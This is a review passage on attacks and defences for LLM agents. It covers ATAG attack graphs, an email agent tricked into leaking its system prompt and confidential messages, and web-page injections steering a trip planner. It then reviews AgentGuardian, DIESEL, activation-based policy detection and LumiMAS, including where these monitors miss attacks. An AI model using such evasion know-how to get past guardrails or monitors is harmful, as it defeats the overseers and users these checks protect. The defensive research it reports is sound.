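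ATAG adds facts about which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass data to each other, which outside services and LLM each agent uses, and which guardrails it lacks. A guardrail here is a check on an agent's input or output, such as input sanitization, which removes hostile text before the agent reads it. Gandhi and colleagues also wrote rules for two kinds of attack, misinformation and data leakage. They call the method semi-automated.

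The facts about weaknesses in each LLM come from a database that the researchers built. Its public page, *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, lists 13 fields for each record, including the attack, the LLM version, the type of tools involved, the attack success rate, the severity and the source. One record describes an attack called Phantom on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in which a single malicious file in a document collection changes the model's answers. The record lists a success rate of 64% and medium severity.

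When the first version of the ATAG paper appeared, the database had 44 records on 37 LLM versions, taken from three papers and the group's own attacks. MulVAL treats a missing fact as false, so an untested model can look safer in the graph than one that has been studied closely.

### How one missing check opens a whole path

The misinformation rules involve three agents. Agent A receives the user's request, agent B searches the internet, and agent C writes the final answer.

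1. If A receives user input, its LLM is vulnerable to a malicious link and it has no input sanitization, then A is vulnerable to prompt injection.
2. If A is vulnerable to prompt injection and passes data to B, and B has internet access and an LLM that an attacker can steer to a malicious site, then B is vulnerable to excessive agency.
3. If B is vulnerable to excessive agency and passes data to C, and C produces the output with an LLM that accepts planted content, then C is vulnerable to misinformation.

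If the developer adds input sanitization to A, the first rule no longer applies, because it requires that A lack sanitization. The second rule depends on the conclusion of the first, and the third on that of the second, so the whole path disappears from the graph. Cutting off B's internet access would also break the path, but it would make B useless for research. A developer can use the graph to look for the least disruptive change that blocks an attack.

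The answer's accuracy depends on the rules, which here make B vulnerable only through A. But the group's work on web-use agents showed that an agent can also pick up an injection directly from a page it finds during an innocent search. Sanitizing the user's request would leave no path in the graph, but it would not stop that attack. An analyst could add a rule to represent the attack, but only after thinking of it.

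Gandhi and colleagues applied the rules to a trip planner with this structure, whose three agents all ran on GPT-4o mini. The attack required someone other than the user to add an instruction to the travel request, a demanding precondition. The instruction sent the research agent to the attacker's website, where hidden text recommended false attractions. The last agent then added a location chosen by the attacker to the itinerary, which could lead the traveller into danger.

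The second application answered email and was easier to reach, because the attacker only had to send a message. An orchestrator gave tasks to four other agents, which fetched the mail, sorted it by category, set priorities and wrote replies. The attacker's first email combined a threat with a request for the sorting agent's configuration. The sorting agent included its system prompt in its output, and the reply-writing agent sent the prompt to the attacker. The researchers don't report testing the request without the threat, so the threat's effect is unknown.

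The second email was disguised as an urgent work request. It led the reply-writing agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send the attacker their senders, subjects and opening words. The agent's normal permissions allowed every action. In the graph for this application, the data theft depends on the earlier leak of the system prompt, but an attacker who guessed how the application worked could have sent the second email without that leak.

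The graphs contained every step of both attacks, but the researchers had written the rules with these attacks in mind. The result therefore shows that ATAG can describe attacks across several agents, but not that it can discover them. A stronger test would apply existing rules to an unfamiliar application and check whether the predicted attacks work.

### Guardrails that work only some of the time

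ATAG also ranks the paths by risk. It multiplies the attack success rates along a path, together with a score for each rule. If every rule has a score of 1 and the success rates of three steps are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the risk of the path is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

This treats the steps as independent. But both applications run every agent on the same LLM, so a text that misleads one agent may well mislead the next, and the true risk could be higher. The database also lacks some rates, such as the one for theft of the system prompt in the email application.

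A more serious problem is that ATAG counts a guardrail as either present or absent. Real filters stop some attacks and let others through. Suppose that input sanitization catches 90% of injections. ATAG would remove the path, but one attack in ten would still pass the filter, and the risk would be 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024 for each attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 91% chance of at least one success:

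1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

As with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, the actual figure would probably be lower, but not zero. ATAG could represent this by keeping the path and multiplying its risk by the share of attacks that get past the filter. Measuring that share is harder, because it changes as attackers adapt. The June 2026 version of the paper adds a third application, but its abstract mentions no such change in how ATAG treats guardrails.

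## Defences: limits on tool calls, checks on output and monitoring

*Mind the Web* ends with eleven countermeasures for web-use agents, none of which Shapira and colleagues measured. They sort them into three groups:

- **Oversight.** The agent asks the user to confirm risky actions, keeps a log of sensitive ones, or identifies itself to websites as an agent, so that a site can check its comments more strictly.
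- **Execution constraints.** Software outside the model limits what the agent can do. The options are least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task needs), a cap on the number of actions, and a classifier that scans pages for injections.
- **Task-aware reasoning.** Further checks test whether the agent is still doing the user's task. For example, the agent answers several versions of the user's question, and conflicting answers suggest an injection that worked on only one of them. Alternatively, several models propose the next step and the agent acts only if most of them agree.

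Asking the user to confirm an action works best when the action is easy to recognise, such as turning on a camera. A redirection to a supposedly newer version of a page can look like a routine step, so the agent may never ask the user to confirm it.

### A judge that does not read the page

One of the task-aware proposals is a second LLM that approves or rejects each action. This judge receives only the user's original task and the proposed action, so hostile text on a page cannot influence it directly. If the user asked for a summary of the page and the agent tries to post a comment, the mismatch is clear. Shapira and colleagues warn that giving the judge the agent's reasoning as well might remove this protection, because the reasoning could repeat the attacker's argument.

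The isolation also keeps useful information from the judge. Suppose the agent proposes to open an unfamiliar address because a notice says the page has moved. The judge receives the same task and the same kind of action whether the site's owner or an attacker wrote the notice, so it will block some legitimate redirections or allow some hostile ones. Almost any action could fit an open-ended task, such as working through an onboarding checklist. The isolation is incomplete if the action contains text from the page, such as a comment to post. The judge checks actions but not answers, so it would miss a false summary.

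Shapira and colleagues concede that these protections add delay, interrupt tasks or reduce the agent's autonomy, which is the main reason to use such an agent. Operator already paused to ask for approval of some actions that users expected it to take on its own. A judge requires an extra model run for every action, and comparing answers to three versions of a question requires doing the task three times.

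### AgentGuardian: learning an agent's normal behaviour

Least privilege requires someone to decide what the agent may do. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives these limits from records of normal use. During a staging period, users give the agent ordinary tasks while a monitoring program records its tool calls and their inputs. A second program turns these records into rules. After staging, a third program checks every tool call against the rules. If a call breaks one, the program raises an alert and notifies the agent's LLM, and in critical cases it can stop the agent.

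Some of the rules concern the order of calls. AgentGuardian builds a control flow graph, a diagram of which tool call may follow which:

*G* = (*V*, *E*)

The nodes *V* are the tool calls in the traces, and *E* is the set of arrows between them. An arrow leads from tool *a* to tool *b* only if *b* came directly after *a* in at least one benign trace. Suppose that staging an office assistant produced three traces:

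1. List files → read file → send email
2. List files → read file → read file → send email
3. Search the web → save notes

Later, during a web search, the assistant finds a page with a hidden instruction to look for the payroll file and email it to a stranger. The assistant then tries to list files, but AgentGuardian blocks the call because no trace contains a file listing after a search.

Suppose the hostile instruction is in one of the company's files and tells the assistant to email the contents to an outside address. The assistant lists the files, reads one and sends an email, as in the first trace. The graph permits this sequence, so only a rule about the input, such as one that requires a company address, can stop the attack.

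If a policy checked only neighbouring pairs of calls, an attacker could join the start of one trace to the end of another. The paper's example policy is stricter because it lists the whole sequences of calls that may precede each tool.

To write the input rules, AgentGuardian converts each recorded call into a list of 150 numbers. Six are measurements such as the token count, time of day and processing time. The rest represent the tool, its input, the model's reasoning and the result. AgentGuardian then groups similar calls and writes a rule for each group. The rule sets a permitted range for numeric values and a regular expression for text, which is a pattern such as "any address ending in the company's domain". Claude Sonnet 4.5 merges the draft patterns into a shorter set. A call may proceed only if its place in the sequence is permitted and its input and measurements satisfy at least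 one group's rule.

### Detection and false alarms

Abaev and colleagues tested two applications running on GPT-4.1. Knowledge Assistant researches a topic and emails a summary, and IT Support diagnoses computer faults and can run commands. For each application, they used 60 benign requests for staging, then tested with 40 other benign requests and 10 misleading ones.

| Outcome | Knowledge Assistant | IT Support | Total |
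|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading request accepted | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Benign request wrongly blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Benign request stopped after an error by the model | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

In the six cases in the last row, the model had invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool. AgentGuardian was right to intervene, but the user still did not get the expected result. Of the 80 benign requests, 14 (17.5%) failed for one reason or the other. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the model's own errors rose from 4 to 24 in Knowledge Assistant and from 2 to 13 in IT Support.

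Because the test included only 20 misleading requests, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that AgentGuardian misses runs from about 3% to 30%. False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a system with these rates would wrongly block about 100 benign requests for each attack it caught.

The choice of misleading requests also limits what the results can show. The paper's two examples for Knowledge Assistant combine a malformed email address with a system folder or a future year, so they are closer to faulty input than to prompt injection. The IT Support examples are direct injections that follow an ordinary complaint with an instruction to run a system command. None of the examples arrives through outside content. A well-formed hostile address would be harder to detect. Knowledge Assistant's benign requests included recipients at Gmail and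 at several organisations, so rules learned from them would probably accept an attacker's ordinary Gmail address.

Abaev and colleagues say that the example policy limits the agent to text files in two folders, but one alternative in the printed pattern accepts almost any path ending in ".txt". Someone should therefore review the generated rules before relying on them.

### Can staging be clean and complete?

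AgentGuardian assumes that nobody attacks the agent during staging. Otherwise, a single hostile trace could add arrows to the graph, and the attack would then count as normal behaviour. Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare traces or having IT staff review them, but excluding them also removes rare legitimate tasks.

Staging also has to cover legitimate use. If a workflow accounts for a share *q* of all requests, the chance that it never appears in 60 independent traces is

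(1 − *q*)⁶⁰

This is about 55% for a workflow that makes up 1% of requests, and 5% for one that makes up 5%. In the tests, half of the wrongly blocked requests had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half followed sequences that differed from the learned workflows. A longer staging period would reduce both kinds of error but would also give attackers more time to contaminate the traces.

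With ten traces, the pattern for the tool that writes files accepted any text, and with 60 it was much more specific. However, Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot reliably separate harmless from hostile instructions in free text. This matters for tools that accept input such as a search query or the body of an email.

### Fixing the plan or the permissions in advance

Two earlier systems, CaMeL and Progent, do not depend on observing normal use. As Abaev and colleagues describe them, CaMeL separates a trusted plan from untrusted content and tracks where data comes from, while Progent provides a language for writing tool and data permissions. In the office assistant example, a system that tracks the origin of data could refuse to use an email address from the hostile file, even if the address looked normal. The onboarding checklist is harder for such a system because the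 document determines the steps, so the agent cannot complete its plan before reading it.

Abaev and colleagues cite Progent as evidence that strict permissions can reduce the attack success rate almost to zero. They object that people must write the permissions and cannot list every valid input, such as every destination in a travel application. But their comparison table weakens this objection, because there they note that an LLM can generate Progent's policies and that both systems restrict what an agent can do rather than listing permitted values.

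AgentGuardian saves work, but it infers what should be allowed from what has happened before. If an agent routinely uses a permission it should never have had, AgentGuardian will treat this as normal. The three systems have no comparable success rates, because Abaev and colleagues used their own scenarios instead of a standard test such as AgentDojo.

### DIESEL: steering the model's words

Limits on tools do not help when the harm is in the answer itself. Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, change how a model chooses its next token. DIESEL takes the five most probable tokens and adds each in turn to the response so far. A small separate model then measures how close each version is in meaning to a list of unwanted concepts, written in plain language. The safety score γ is 1 minus the similarity to the closest concept. DIESEL then picks the token with the highest combined score:

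*S* = *P* + α · *d* · γ

Here *P* is the token's original probability, *d* is the difference between the highest and lowest safety scores among the five, and α is a weight, set to 15. Suppose the least safe candidate has a probability of 0.70 and a safety score of 0.62, and the safest has 0.20 and 0.82. The difference *d* is 0.20, so their combined scores are

0.70 + 15 × 0.20 × 0.62 = 2.56
0.20 + 15 × 0.20 × 0.82 = 2.66

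DIESEL selects the safer token. If that token's safety score were only 0.70, *d* would fall to 0.08 and the more probable token would be selected instead, with a score of 1.44 against 1.04. DIESEL therefore barely changes the model's output when the candidates are about equally safe. If the safest candidate has a safety score below 0.6, DIESEL ends the response with a refusal.

The similarity check covers only the response, so the wording of a jailbreak cannot affect it directly. Ganon and colleagues tested four published jailbreak methods with harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives the attack success rates with and without DIESEL.

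| Jailbreak | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 93% → 22% | 88% → 24% | 91% → 35% |
| AutoDAN | 61% → 19% | 93% → 15% | 69% → 19% |
| DeepInception | 5% → 2% | 44% → 12% | 54% → 19% |
| GCG | 7% → 5% | 65% → 20% | 90% → 40% |

In ten of the twelve combinations, DIESEL came first or second among the five defences tested. Against GCG, which adds incoherent text to the request, a simple filter for improbable text did better, stopping every attack. DIESEL lowered accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks by at most two percentage points, and responses took 1.27 to 2.02 times as long.

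DIESEL cannot take back a token it has already chosen, and Ganon and colleagues expect it to have trouble with vague concepts such as misinformation. It also offers little protection against prompt injection, which need not involve any unwanted concept. To use DIESEL, developers need to control how the model picks its tokens, which usually means running the model themselves.

### Detecting policy violations inside the model

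Organisations also have their own rules, such as a bank's limits on financial advice. According to an outline of Rachmil's talk at an OWASP conference, existing methods work poorly with many changing rules because regular expressions become impossible to maintain, trained classifiers need constant retraining, and LLM judges are slow and expensive. AgentGuardian generates its regular expressions automatically, which makes them easier to maintain, but it still has to update them.

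Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2026) instead look for violations in a model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes while processing text. Papernotes' *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, an unofficial summary, describes the procedure. The researchers first record the activations *x* for responses that comply with the policy and calculate their average μ. A matrix *W* then rescales the activations so that compliant responses vary equally in every direction. The score for a new response is its distance from the average:

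*s* = ‖*W*(*x* − μ)‖

A score above a threshold counts as a violation. The method needs no further training of the model, but it needs a few examples of compliant and violating responses to choose the threshold and the layer of the model to examine.

Rachmil and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 86.0%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of violations that the detector finds:

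F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector catches 86 of 100 violations and raises 14 false alarms, its precision, recall and F1 are all 86%. But F1 depends on how common violations are in the test. If they make up half the cases, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67%.

Wizwand's *Policy Violation Detection on DynaBench (test)* lists results on DynaBench, a set of conversations for testing compliance with policies. The method scored 86.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, 78.4%, 75.6% and 75.2% with three other models, and 66.8% with Mistral-7B. The baselines included DynaGuard-8B, which was specially trained and scored 73.1%, GPT-4o mini as a judge, at 70.1%, and LlamaGuard-3, a filter for general safety rules, at 20.9%. The method beat every baseline with four of the five models, but its advantage depends heavily on the model.

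According to Papernotes, the check takes about 0.03 seconds if the application already runs the model, compared with 1.47 seconds for the GPT-4o mini judge. Applications that use a closed model through a provider need a second, open model to supply the activations, which takes longer. The check may also handle context poorly. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested detectors of harmful requests that also use activations, and says they detect risk but cannot judge context. Company rules often depend on context, such as whether the person asking is a customer or a member of staff.

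### LumiMAS: looking for unusual behaviour across several agents

ATAG predicts attack paths before a system goes into use, whereas *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors several agents as they work. It logs every model run and tool call in the system. From the logs it extracts measurements, such as running time and token use, and the meaning of what the agents write. A neural network called an autoencoder learns from normal runs to compress and reconstruct these data. It reconstructs unfamiliar behaviour less accurately, so a large error triggers an alarm. Two LLM-based agents then classify the problem and look for the agent that caused it.

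The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. Each test set had 100 normal runs and 100 with a failure. The table covers agents running on GPT-4o mini. It compares GPT-4o as a judge with the version of LumiMAS that uses both kinds of data.

| Failure | LumiMAS: detected | LumiMAS: false alarms | GPT-4o judge: detected | GPT-4o judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
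| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Direct injection | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Indirect injection | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned document database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

LumiMAS was much better than the judge at detecting indirect injection without constant false alarms. But the attack in this test sent the agent through an endless series of links, which greatly changes running time and token use. An injection that causes one extra email would be less noticeable. For poisoned databases, LumiMAS flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. A version that used only the meaning of the text did better, detecting 71% of faulty runs with a 28% false alarm rate.

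LumiMAS raised false alarms on an average of 27% of normal runs across all the tests. Solomon and colleagues report that the classification agent removes about 60% of these false alarms, but it often mistakes attacks for hallucinations. That could lead a security team to treat an attack as a harmless error.

The detector takes less than 0.06 seconds on average, while the fastest LLM-based method takes more than eight. LumiMAS can react only after unusual behaviour appears in the log, so an alarm may come after the system has sent an email. Like AgentGuardian, LumiMAS learns from normal runs, and it needs retraining after some changes, such as replacing a tool.

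### Attackers who adapt

Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks may fail against attackers who adapt to them. *The attacker moves second*, a 2026 paper cited in *AutoDojo* (2026), reports this for defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The same objection applies to the test results for AgentGuardian, DIESEL, Rachmil and colleagues' detector and LumiMAS, as well as to semantic gating for CE-MCP. One of the jailbreaks used against DIESEL is called "Adaptive", but it was already public and was not designed to defeat DIESEL.

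AgentGuardian's control flow graph is less exposed to manipulative wording than a defence that relies on an LLM's judgement, because ordinary program code rejects a forbidden sequence of tool calls however the request is worded. An attacker could still look for a harmful action that uses only permitted sequences and inputs. Abaev and colleagues' 20 misleading requests do not show how often such a search would succeed.
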